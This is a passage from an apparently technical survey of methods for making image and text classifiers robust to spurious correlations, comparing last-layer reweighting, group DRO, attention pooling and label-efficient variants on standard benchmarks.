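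| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| All test images | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM, and they report that its accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%. But a different group is the worst after refitting, so WGA by the usual definition rises only to 77.7%, a gain of 13 points instead of 21. The refitted model misses far fewer cancers, but it wrongly flags 22% of the benign lesions without a patch, up from 6%.

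After refitting, the model is more accurate on lesions with patches than on those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. If it still treated a patch simply as evidence of a benign lesion, patches would lower its accuracy on malignant lesions. A plausible explanation is that the patches on benign lesions are real and those on malignant lesions are pasted in, so the new last layer can use the difference to tell the classes apart. In that case, the refitting data introduced a new spurious cue, which group balancing could not remove because the group labels record only whether a patch is present.

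Le and colleagues did not examine that possibility. They first looked at the last layer's weights and found that DFR had set 96% of them to zero on ISIC Skin and 65% on Waterbirds, which they interpret as the removal of many irrelevant features. The size of the reweighting set explains much of this sparsity. A fit with an L1 penalty generally has no more nonzero weights than examples, so a fit to 240 images sets at least about 88% of the 2,048 weights to zero.

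Next they used class activation maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction. In ResNet-50, each entry of the embedding is the average of a feature map, a grid of values $A_j[h,w]$ that records how strongly feature $j$ responds at each location. With a grid of $H \times W$ locations, the logit is therefore itself an average over locations:

$$\sum_j w_j e_j + b = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\Big(\sum_j w_j A_j[h,w]\Big) + b.$$

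Le and colleagues show activation maps, which plot the inner sum, for three benign lesions with patches. In one, refitting the last layer moved the emphasis from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion gained weight but the patch still contributed.

Maps of single neurons (the entries of the embedding) suggested why. DFR had given zero weight to neurons that responded only to patches, image borders or plain skin, and had kept those that responded only to the lesion. But it had also kept, with large weights, some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

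The mixed neurons illustrate entanglement, but they are limited evidence that it is a problem. Le and colleagues show one neuron of each kind on a few images and do not report how common each kind is. A mixed neuron can also be harmless, because another neuron's weight can cancel its response to the patch. The maps of whole images are better evidence because they include any such cancellation, but there are only three. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not hold for other datasets. They also leave open whether the problem is the features or how logistic regression chooses among them.

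### Selecting features from every layer

If a network discards useful information on the way to its last layer, earlier layers may still contain it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore combine DFR with Head2Toe, a transfer-learning method that draws on every layer. After ordinary ERM training, they join the features from all layers into one long vector and train a linear classifier on it with group-balanced data. The penalty in this step is a group lasso,

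$$\sum_j \lVert w_j \rVert_2,$$

where $w_j$ contains the weights that connect feature $j$ to all the classes. Unlike an L1 penalty, it keeps or drops all of a feature's weights together. The size of $\lVert w_j \rVert_2$ then serves as a relevance score. The method keeps a top percentage of the features and trains a new linear classifier on them, again with group-balanced data. The extractor stays frozen throughout.

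The table compares WGA in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. HAM10000 is another dataset of skin lesions.

| Dataset | DFR | All-layer features |
|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 88.6 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.9 ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 | 67.3 ± 2.6 | 69.7 ± 1.8 |

Only the CelebA gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and it brings the score roughly level with the 88.3% that DFR reached in the 2022 experiments. On Waterbirds, the all-layer method loses almost two points. Hameed and colleagues suggest that this dataset is simpler and that ImageNet features already suffice for it. The all-layer method also has more settings to tune, including the share of features to keep.

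Most of the features that Hameed and colleagues selected came from the last few layers, even though all layers were available. This suggests that the networks had not discarded much that a linear classifier could use. When they selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features in those layers.

### Replacing the average with attention

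Chew and Wang trace the problem to one specific step, the average that turns each feature map into a single entry of the embedding. Suppose the bird occupies the locations $B$ in an image and the background occupies the rest. Average pooling then gives

$$e_j = \frac{1}{HW}\Big(\sum_{(h,w)\in B} A_j[h,w] + \sum_{(h,w)\notin B} A_j[h,w]\Big).$$

After pooling, a feature map that responds to both contributes only the sum of the two responses, like the single entry $s$ at the start of this section. Before pooling, the two responses are at different positions in the map.

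To measure entanglement, Chew and Wang replace one part of an image with the same part of another image and record how much the output changes. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change from replacing the core part and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the change from replacing the spurious part, the core effect percentage is the average over images of

$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}} + E_{\text{spu}}} \times 100\%.$$

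A value near 100% means that the output depends almost entirely on the core part. Unlike an activation map, this measure is based on an intervention. Chew and Wang applied it to a ten-class version of Dominoes, with a photograph as the core part and a digit as the spurious part. In the ERM network, whole feature maps typically scored around 50%, but single locations within them often scored close to 0% or 100%. The entanglement therefore arises mostly at the pooling step.

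Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) replaces the fixed average with a weighted one whose weights depend on the image:

$$e_j = \sum_{h,w} a_j[h,w]\,A_j[h,w].$$

An attention module computes the weights $a_j[h,w]$. It compares each of its learned query vectors with the features at every location and gives more weight to locations that match well. It uses the resulting averages to adapt the queries to the image, then repeats the comparison with the adapted queries. The module receives no information about the positions of locations, so it can weight them only by their content. DAR trains this module and a new last layer on a balanced set of 1,000 images, while the convolutional layers stay frozen.

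The next table gives the core effect percentage of the final predictions on Dominoes.

| Model | Core effect percentage |
|---|---:|
| ERM | 69.9% |
| DFR | 81.6% |
| DFR with an additional fully connected layer | 83.0% |
| DFR that also retrains the last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| DAR | 95.2% |
| ERM trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

DFR closes a little under half of the gap between ERM and a network trained on data without the spurious correlation. DAR closes almost all of it with the same balanced images. Extra capacity does not explain the difference, because retraining the last convolutional layer involves more parameters than DAR but closes less of the gap.

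The gains in accuracy are smaller. DAR's accuracy, averaged over the minority groups, is higher than DFR's by 4.0 points on Spawrious (generated photographs of dogs), 3.9 on Spuco-Animals, 3.4 on Dominoes, 2.6 on UrbanCars, 1.3 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA. The CelebA difference is within the variation between runs. Chew and Wang report that DAR kept its advantage with a larger network, with pretraining and with a weaker spurious correlation.

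The Colored MNIST result supports their explanation particularly well, because DAR did no better than DFR there. The spurious attribute is the color of the digit itself, so the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels and no weighting of locations can separate them. The small gain on Waterbirds is harder to reconcile with pooling as the main bottleneck, because the bird and background are in different places. The lack of pretraining may have left the convolutional features too weak for better pooling to help much. Consistent with this, training the extractor on Spuco-Animals with a loss designed to produce better features improved both DFR and DAR.

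Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, change which connections the whole network uses. They found that an ERM network's embeddings of CelebA images form clusters by attributes such as gender, age and beards, even within one hair color. Their method, PRUSC, freezes the network's weights and learns which of them to keep. Its loss moves images of the same class closer together and images that share a spurious attribute further apart, using the clusters in place of group labels. They report higher WGA than other methods without group labels on CelebA, ISIC Skin and Waterbirds. The clusters alone do not prove that refitting the last layer would fail, since a linear layer can ignore a difference between clusters that lies in a separate direction from the core feature.

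### The case for leaving the other layers alone

DFR's defenders reply that deeper changes need more balanced data than is usually available. In the layer-by-layer comparison described earlier, retraining more than the last two layers on a few hundred balanced images lowered WGA. Qiu and colleagues say the last layer needs far less data because it has several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the whole network. They add that a small reweighting set leaves most of the training data for learning the features. Retraining more layers might require a larger held-out set, and taking that set from the training data could make the features worse.

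This argument is strong against retraining whole blocks from scratch, but weaker against the remedies above. The all-layer method and DAR both keep the learned features and change only how a small new part selects or combines them. DAR improved on DFR with only 1,000 balanced images. Even retraining the last convolutional layer gave a modest improvement in those experiments, whereas retraining the last block lowered WGA in the 2022 experiments. The 2022 networks were pretrained and had somewhat fewer balanced images, so retraining the block discarded better features and left less data for learning new ones.

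The argument no longer applies when data are abundant, as an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues illustrates. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet tends to recognize objects by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, it followed shape in only 21.4% of cases. Refitting its last layer on 1.2 million stylized images, with their original textures removed, raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on the same kind of images raised it to 81.4%, but that network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.3%, compared with 65.1% for the refitted network. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that retraining from scratch is still preferable when the network should rely on shape as much as possible.

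## Whether ordinary training has learned the core feature

Refitting the last layer can help only if the embedding already contains the core feature. Researchers measure this by decodability, the accuracy with which a linear classifier fitted on the embeddings predicts a given feature. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) after deep feature reweighting (DFR) is one such measurement. A simpler test removes the spurious attribute from the input without changing the network.

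### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds, keeping each bird as a separate cut-out so they could also show it on a plain grey background. They trained ResNet-50 networks, initialized with ImageNet weights, on four versions of the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on normal and grey images. On grey images, WGA is the accuracy on whichever type of bird the network classifies less well.

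| Training images | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained only on images of birds against their usual backgrounds, so nothing in its training favored using the bird over the background. It does badly on normal images, but on images with grey backgrounds it gets 94.0%, only 1.5 points less than a network trained on such images.

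The result also holds when the task is to classify the background and the bird is the spurious attribute. A network trained without minority examples had a WGA of 36.1% on normal images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. This network relied on the bird, although networks are often said to favor backgrounds.

The network in the bottom row of the table could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds, yet its WGA is 20 points lower on images with backgrounds. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower WGA about as much as a learned correlation does, so a low score on normal images doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned one.

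Good accuracy on grey backgrounds shows that the network responds to the bird, but not that a linear layer can separate the bird from a real background. In the two earlier examples, setting $z_s = 0$ leaves only $z_c$, which gives 84.1% accuracy whether the embedding holds the two features separately or only as the sum $z_c + z_s$. But with only the sum, no last layer can lift WGA above 50% on normal inputs.

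Testing whether ordinary training has learned the core feature requires refitting the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks without minority examples, then fitted a new last layer on group-balanced training data that included them. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) in percent, with standard deep feature reweighting (DFR) for comparison.

| Dataset | ERM without minority groups | After refitting | Standard DFR |
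|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 31.9 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 21.7 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.0 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 8.4 | 66.5 | 70.1 |

The feature extractors' training data contained no counterexamples to the spurious correlation, but refitting the last layer still came within four points of standard DFR on every dataset. This is better evidence than the results on grey images, since the background, gender or negation word was present at test time. However, all these networks were pretrained, so they may have learned the core features before being trained on this data.

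### Dominoes and the control for transfer

In their experiments on Dominoes, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 from random weights instead of using a pretrained network. The spurious attribute is again a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of the image. The core feature, in the bottom half, is a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a photograph of a car or truck, depending on the version of the dataset. Earlier work had found that networks can rely entirely on the simple half of such images.

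When the two halves agreed in 100% of training images, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 0% on all three versions of the dataset. Blanking the top half is a poor test here of whether the network has learned the core feature. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black rectangle looks more like a 1 and may push the network's prediction toward one class. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression on the network's embeddings of held-out images with balanced groups. For an upper bound, they trained and tested a network on images with the top half blank.

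At correlations of 95% and 99%, the core feature was almost as decodable on all three versions as this bound allows. At 100%, decodability stayed high for the digits and the clothing but was poor for cars and trucks.

High decodability alone does not prove that the network learned the core feature. A network that has learned to tell 0 from 1 has detectors for strokes and edges that might also help tell a coat from a dress. To test for such transfer, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digit alone, then refitted its last layer on complete images.

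| Core feature | WGA from transfer alone | Decoded WGA at 100% correlation |
|---|---:|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| coat or dress | 92.1% | about the same as transfer |
| car or truck | 61.4% | about the same as transfer |

At correlations below 100%, decoding beat transfer on all three versions, so the networks had learned something about the core feature. With a perfect correlation, decoding beat transfer only on the 7-or-9 version. A linear layer can still recover the label on the clothing version, but features learned for the digit explain that just as well. The origin of the features matters for the claim that ordinary training learns core features even when a simpler cue predicts the label perfectly, but not for someone who only wants to refit the last layer.

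ColorMNIST shows a more gradual decline in decodability. Its five classes are pairs of digits (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). Each class usually appears in one color in the training data, but colors are random in the validation and test sets. The next table gives WGA for a small convolutional network, also trained from random weights.

| Training digits in their class's usual color | ERM | DFR |
|---:|---:|---:|
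| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Without any correlation, ERM reached 94.5%. At correlations up to 95%, refitting came within three points of that, while the ERM score fell by more than half. Most of the information loss occurred between 95% and 99.5%. The 77.3% in the last row is hard to interpret because ColorMNIST had no transfer control. A network trained only to recognize colors might preserve much of the information about digits, since they are simple shapes.

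### Features from ERM and from group DRO

If ordinary training learned poor core features, a method designed to resist spurious correlations should learn better ones. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training networks with ERM and with group DRO, then refitting the last layer of both identically. Group DRO was stopped at its highest validation WGA. The scores are WGA in percent, and CivilComments has the four merged groups.

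| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO, then DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Before last-layer refitting, group DRO leads ERM by 6 to 47 points. Afterwards, the two methods are within two points of each other on all four datasets, and ERM leads on two. Izmailov and colleagues infer that group DRO succeeds mainly by weighting features better in the last layer and does not learn a better representation of the core feature.

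A comparison of many group DRO runs led to the same inference. Refitting the last layer did not improve the best runs, which suggests that group DRO had already found a nearly optimal one. Runs that continued to the end of training had much lower worst-group accuracy (WGA), and refitting recovered most of the loss, raising WGA from 68.5% to 88.2% on Waterbirds and from 66.3% to 90.4% on CelebA. Late in training, the last layer apparently shifts weight toward the spurious feature while the core feature stays in the embedding.

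DFR's score is a lower bound on decodability because, as Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge, DFR may not find the best linear classifier. On CivilComments, refitting lowered group DRO's score from 80.4% to 77.3%. The discarded last layer was also a linear classifier on the same embeddings, so DFR evidently missed a better one. Preprocessing can also affect how well a linear classifier does. When Holstege and colleagues fitted ordinary class-balanced classifiers on skewed Waterbirds data, whitening the same embeddings raised WGA by 13.5 points. A gap of one or two points between ERM and group DRO features could therefore be due to the fit as much as to the features.

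Two networks' features can also differ even when the core feature is equally decodable from both. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM and another with group DRO, then trained both last layers by plain ERM. WGA with the ERM features was 51.6% on Waterbirds and 39.6% on CelebA, compared with the 73.8% and 47.0% given earlier for group DRO. Because both last layers were trained by ERM, the differences must come from the embeddings. Group DRO may have made the background less prominent in them, so that a last layer trained by ERM relied on it less. DFR's accuracy would not reveal such a change, since DFR trains the last layer to ignore the background anyway.

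The two networks also had different optimizers and training lengths, so the group DRO objective may not be responsible for the whole gain. Even so, the conclusion of Izmailov and colleagues is too broad, because their results show that group DRO does not make the core feature much easier to decode, but not that it changes only the last layer.

### Ordinary accuracy as a guide to the features

Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks with ERM on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, from AlexNet to large vision transformers. Worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with the original network's mean accuracy. The relation also held on satellite images but not on chest X-rays.

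Worst-group accuracy (WGA) before refitting predicted WGA after refitting much less well than mean accuracy did. On Waterbirds, many networks had a WGA of around 20% before refitting, whatever their mean accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest WGA before refitting, at 51%, but its mean accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 96.2% for ConvNeXt XLarge, a larger and more recent convolutional network. ConvNeXt networks had the highest WGA after refitting, at 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues infer that networks which do well on ordinary test data have generally learned better core features. If so, a practitioner can choose a feature extractor by its mean accuracy, which can be measured without group labels.

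There is reason to expect this on Waterbirds, because the background alone gives only 95% mean accuracy. A network at 98% must therefore classify many of the minority images correctly, presumably by using the bird itself. But the 78 networks differ in architecture and pretraining. A network pretrained on more photographs may start with better bird features, which would raise both scores without any learning from Waterbirds.

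### What pretraining supplies

To separate the two sources, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of ResNet-50s trained only on ImageNet, only on the benchmark, or on ImageNet and then the benchmark. The table compares the WGA of the ImageNet-only network with the scores given earlier for the other two.

| Training of the feature extractor | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
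| Benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Pretraining accounts for almost all of the performance on Waterbirds. A pretrained network that has never trained on the dataset comes within about four points of the full procedure, while a network trained only on Waterbirds does hardly better than guessing. On CelebA, training on the dataset matters more than pretraining and can supply most of the decodable information about hair color.

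Izmailov and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test and got 88.2% from the ImageNet-only ResNet-50. With a ConvNeXt Large network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset with about 22,000 classes, they got 94% without training the extractor on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

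In the earlier Waterbirds results, a pretrained network could still recognize birds on a grey background after ERM training with a 100% correlation between background and label. This shows that ERM does not erase the network's knowledge of birds, which is enough to justify refitting the last layer of a pretrained network. But it is weak evidence that ERM would learn the bird's shape from scratch when the background predicts the label so well. The tie between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds is similarly limited as evidence, because both started from the same ImageNet features.

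The score of 53.9% doesn't show that the correlation prevents a network from learning the core feature, because the small size of the dataset may explain the score. Separating the two effects would require training a network from random weights on the same number of Waterbirds images without the correlation. If that network's features were just as poor, the correlation would not be the cause.

MultiNLI is a cleaner test of whether ordinary training has learned the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to several language models, including DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, before and after training them on it.

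| Model | WGA after DFR, before training | WGA after DFR, after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

Guessing among three classes gives 33%, so the pretrained BERT embeddings contain very little that a linear layer can use about how two sentences relate. ERM on MultiNLI adds 36 to 42 points for BERT, even though negation words correlate with one of the labels throughout. Pretraining is still necessary. A BERT-Base network trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached only 45.4% after DFR, while the presence of a negation word could be predicted from its embeddings with a worst-group accuracy of 94.9%. The network had learned, or simply preserved, information about negation words without learning the harder feature, how the two sentences relate.

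Pretraining can also introduce spurious features. *ModelDiff* (2022), which compares training procedures by the cues their models use, found signs that Waterbirds networks trained from random weights use yellow as a cue for landbirds. ImageNet-pretrained networks instead seemed to use human faces in the background as a cue for landbirds. The standard group labels do not record either cue, so balancing the groups will not necessarily remove them.

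### Measurements on newer pretrained networks

The 2022 experiments used networks that are now old. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, from November 2026, fitted new last layers on three frozen vision transformers that had not been trained on Waterbirds or CelebA. DINOv2 was trained on unlabeled images, CLIP on captioned images, and ViT-B/16 on labeled ImageNet photographs. The table gives the highest WGA among the five fitting methods, which DFR achieved on Waterbirds and last-layer group DRO achieved on CelebA.

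| Frozen network | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---:|---:|
| DINOv2 | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.7% | 87.4% |
| CLIP | 83.8% | 90.5% |

All three networks make both core features fairly easy to decode, but the best network for birds is the worst for hair color, so no single ranking of the networks by feature quality holds for every task. The ranking also depends somewhat on the fitting method, and DFR used a fixed L2 penalty here instead of its usual tuned L1 penalty.

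On CelebA, a last layer trained with plain ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 20.3% on DINOv2 embeddings and 26.3% on ViT-B/16 embeddings. A last layer trained with group DRO on the same embeddings of the same images scored more than 60 points higher. The feature extractor was frozen, so only the last layer can explain this gap. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, even the ERM layer reached about 84%, so strong features can reduce the problem without any rebalancing of the data.

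Linear classifiers also recovered the spurious features, background and the person's gender, from these networks' embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.96. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) had reported that a linear layer predicts both the label and the spurious feature well. A last layer trained on skewed data can therefore still rely on the spurious feature, however good the pretraining.

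*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie et al., 2026) shows that models also rely on spurious correlations outside these two benchmarks. It compares how well models recognize an object in a usual pairing, such as a skateboard with a person, and in an unusual one, such as a skateboard with a cat. Across five families of current models, including self-supervised networks and multimodal language models, performance was 5.4 to 11.0 points lower on unusual pairings. More pretraining data did not narrow the gap, and larger models narrowed it but did not close it. These figures measure the models' predictions, so they don't establish whether the object is missing from the features or just has too little weight.

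### Conditions that make the core feature decodable

Judging whether a network has learned the core feature requires knowing how well it could do without it. The training counts given earlier determine the best accuracy a classifier could reach from the spurious attribute alone. On CelebA, for instance, most women and most men are not blond, so a classifier that knew only a person's gender could do no better than always answering "not blond". The next table compares this ceiling with the mean accuracy of the ERM networks trained by Kirichenko and colleagues.

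| Dataset | Best accuracy from the spurious attribute alone | ERM mean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| CivilComments | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 85.1% | 95.3% |
| MultiNLI | 38.1% | 82.8% |

An ERM network needs a good deal of information beyond gender to reach 95.3% accuracy on CelebA, and beyond negation to reach 82.8% on MultiNLI. Hair color remains useful on CelebA even when the training set has no blond men, because about a quarter of the women are blond. This helps explain why refitting worked so well on the network trained without blond men, and why CelebA features are decodable without pretraining. On Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label for 95% of the images, so a network gains much less from learning about the birds.

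When a spurious feature predicts the label perfectly, training puts no pressure on the network to learn the core feature. The network then encodes the core information only if features learned for something else happen to carry it, as they did for clothing in Dominoes but not for cars and trucks. Noise in the core feature also weakens the pressure to learn it, and average pooling can entangle features that the network has learned separately, as the previous section described.

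The details of ordinary training seem to matter less, within sensible limits. Izmailov and colleagues found that five passes over the data were enough for nearly the best WGA after DFR, and that longer training did not lower it, even where WGA before DFR fell. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest WGA before DFR and the highest after it. Extreme settings do destroy the features. On MultiNLI, raising weight decay from 0 to 10 cut BERT's WGA after DFR from 73.8% to 39.9%.

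The optimizer may matter more when the core feature is complex. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained a three-layer network on artificial binary inputs, in which a simple function was spuriously correlated with the label and a more complex one determined it. Training with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, made the complex function considerably more decodable than training with stochastic gradient descent did, and the simple function less decodable. Kirichenko, Izmailov and their colleagues refitted image networks that had been trained with stochastic gradient descent, so a different optimizer might have produced better features.

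## How many group-labelled examples are needed

Kirichenko and colleagues describe the reweighting set as small, and the final fit uses only 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA to train 2,048 weights. But the number of images that need group labels can be much larger. Finding the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set required labels for 19,867 images, and any single fit discards 96% of those images.

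### Why the smallest group sets the limit

A balanced subset of $G$ groups can hold at most $G\,n_{\min}$ examples, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, labeling $N$ random examples yields about $\pi N$ members of it. Blond men are 0.92% of CelebA's validation set, so finding each additional one requires labeling about 109 random examples.

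Keeping the surplus majority examples does little to ease this limit. LaBonte and colleagues compared a balanced subset with balanced sampling from all the held-out data. The held-out data are half of the validation set, whose group counts determine the subset sizes below.

| Dataset | Held-out examples | Balanced subset | WGA, all data | WGA, subset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 600 | about 270 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
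| CelebA | 9,934 | about 370 | 87.0% | 88.1% |
| CivilComments | 22,590 | about 4,200 | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| MultiNLI | 41,231 | about 1,800 | 70.8% | 68.3% |

On CelebA, retraining on 9,934 images did no better than retraining on about 370. On the two text datasets, using more examples added around 2.5 points, only a little more than the variation between runs.

Class labels can reduce the number of group labels needed to find rare examples. The validation set contains 3,056 blond people, of whom 182 are men. Recording the gender of those 3,056 people and a few hundred others would produce the same balanced set with roughly 3,500 group labels instead of 19,867. This requires knowing which class contains the rare group.

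### Varying the share of the worst group

The CelebA experiment in which LaBonte and colleagues replaced blond men with blond women was part of a larger test on all four datasets. They always kept the total fixed. When they cut the blond men from 92 to 23, they raised the blond women from 92 to 161 and left the two non-blond groups at 92 each. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, two groups did about equally badly under ERM, so the researchers cut both together.

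| Worst-group data kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM, no refitting | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| 2.5% | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 12.5% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 67.6% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% |
| 100% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% |

LaBonte and colleagues say that the first quarter of the worst-group data brings 67% of the gain over ERM on average. But their figures for the individual datasets average 56%: 7% on Waterbirds, 77% on CelebA, 95% on CivilComments and 44% on MultiNLI.

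Both averages hide differences between the datasets. The total gain on MultiNLI is 0.9 points, less than half the standard deviation between runs. On CivilComments, 2.5% of the worst-group data is enough for almost all of the gain, so it must come from balancing the classes. That leaves CelebA and Waterbirds, which behave very differently.

On CelebA the returns diminish quickly. Increasing the number of blond men from about two to 23 adds 17.1 points (0.8 per man). The next 23 add 5.5 points (0.24 per man), and the last 46 add 5.0 (0.11 per man).

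On Waterbirds, refitting with a quarter of the worst-group data, only about eight images per minority group, brings almost no gain. Refitting with less than that is worse than leaving the network unchanged. At 2.5%, the reweighting set contains no minority images, so the background predicts the label perfectly in that set, making it an even better cue than in the training data.

Because the total stays fixed, these scores don't show how a small balanced set would perform. The CelebA classifier that scored 78.2% used 23 images of blond men and 345 other images. A balanced set with 23 images from each group would have only 92.

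### Labels for fitting and labels for choosing settings

Qiu and colleagues tested small sets by giving DFR and AFR the same reduced number of group-labeled validation examples. DFR used them to fit the last layer. AFR, which weights examples by the ERM network's errors, used them only to choose its settings. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation set, or five images, AFR achieved nearly its full gain while DFR fell below ERM. AFR was clearly ahead on three of the four datasets when labels were scarce. On CelebA, DFR overtook it as the number of labels grew.

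Fitting the last layer takes more group-labelled examples than choosing its settings, because five images are too few to determine 2,048 weights. Choosing settings only means picking one classifier from a list of already trained ones, and if most of them are good, even a poor choice does little harm.

This probably explains AFR's result better than any information in the five labels. If Qiu and colleagues drew the five images at random, at least one of the two waterbird groups would be missing in about five out of six draws, so the accuracy on those images hardly measures WGA. But AFR has few bad settings on Waterbirds. Its WGA is close to its best at $\gamma = 6$ and declines only slightly up to $\gamma = 30$. Qiu and colleagues explain this with the effective sample size,

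$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \mu_i^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and the weights sum to one. It equals the number of examples when all weights are the same, and one when a single example has all the weight. It drops steeply up to about $\gamma = 6$ and then levels off, because by then nearly all the weight is on the same badly predicted images. Larger values of $\gamma$ therefore produce similar classifiers.

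On CelebA, the network's predictions limit how well AFR can perform, and better settings cannot remove that limit. Group labels provide the information the predictions lack, but a method can only use it by fitting on those labels.

SELF, which fine-tunes the last layer on a few selected examples, also uses group labels only to choose settings. LaBonte and colleagues found that its early-stop disagreement variant worked well with 1% of the usual labels (six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA) and kept more of its performance than DFR did. A random draw of 99 CelebA images contains about one blond man on average, and about 40% of draws contain none. As with AFR, the variant probably worked well because few of the 27 combinations of settings are bad.

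This tolerance has limits, since AFR's scores dropped after tuning on inferred environments. A systematically wrong criterion can apparently do more damage than one based on a few correct labels.

### Errors in the group labels

A small error rate in the group labels can spoil a balanced set, because most of the mislabelled examples come from the majority group. Half of CelebA's validation set contains about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. If 5% of the gender labels are wrong, about 72 of the women are labelled as men and about five of the men as women. The group labelled as blond men then has 158 members, of whom only 54% are men.

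Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, derive the effect for a simplified case with two equally common classes and two equally rare minority groups. Let $\pi$ be the true share of each minority group and $p$ the probability that the label for the spurious attribute is wrong. The share of examples that appear to belong to each minority group is

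$$\tilde\pi = (1-p)\,\pi + p\left(\tfrac12 - \pi\right),$$

where the first term counts true members and the second counts majority examples with a wrong label. After downsampling to equal apparent sizes, the true share of each minority group is

$$\pi_{\text{true}} = \frac{(1-p)\,\pi}{4\tilde\pi} + \frac{p\,\pi}{4\left(\tfrac12-\tilde\pi\right)}.$$

With the 95:5 mix of the Waterbirds training set, $\pi = 0.025$. If the group labels are correct, each minority group makes up the intended 25% of the balanced set. This share falls to 12.6% at 5% label noise, 8.2% at 10% and 4.7% at 20%. At $p = \tfrac12$ the labels carry no information, and the share returns to 2.5%. Stromberg and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a linear classifier fitted by squared error, WGA declines steadily to that of ERM as noise increases. Giving rare groups more weight instead of discarding data has the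 same result.

Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD) fits the last layer without group labels. It first trains a linear classifier on the skewed held-out embeddings with a very strong L1 penalty. The penalty limits the classifier to a few features, which should be mostly spurious on skewed data. RAD treats the examples that this classifier gets wrong as the minority. It then fits the last layer on all the held-out data, giving those examples more weight (20 to 40 times as much on CelebA). Replacing the first classifier's L1 penalty with an L2 penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but made almost no difference on Waterbirds.

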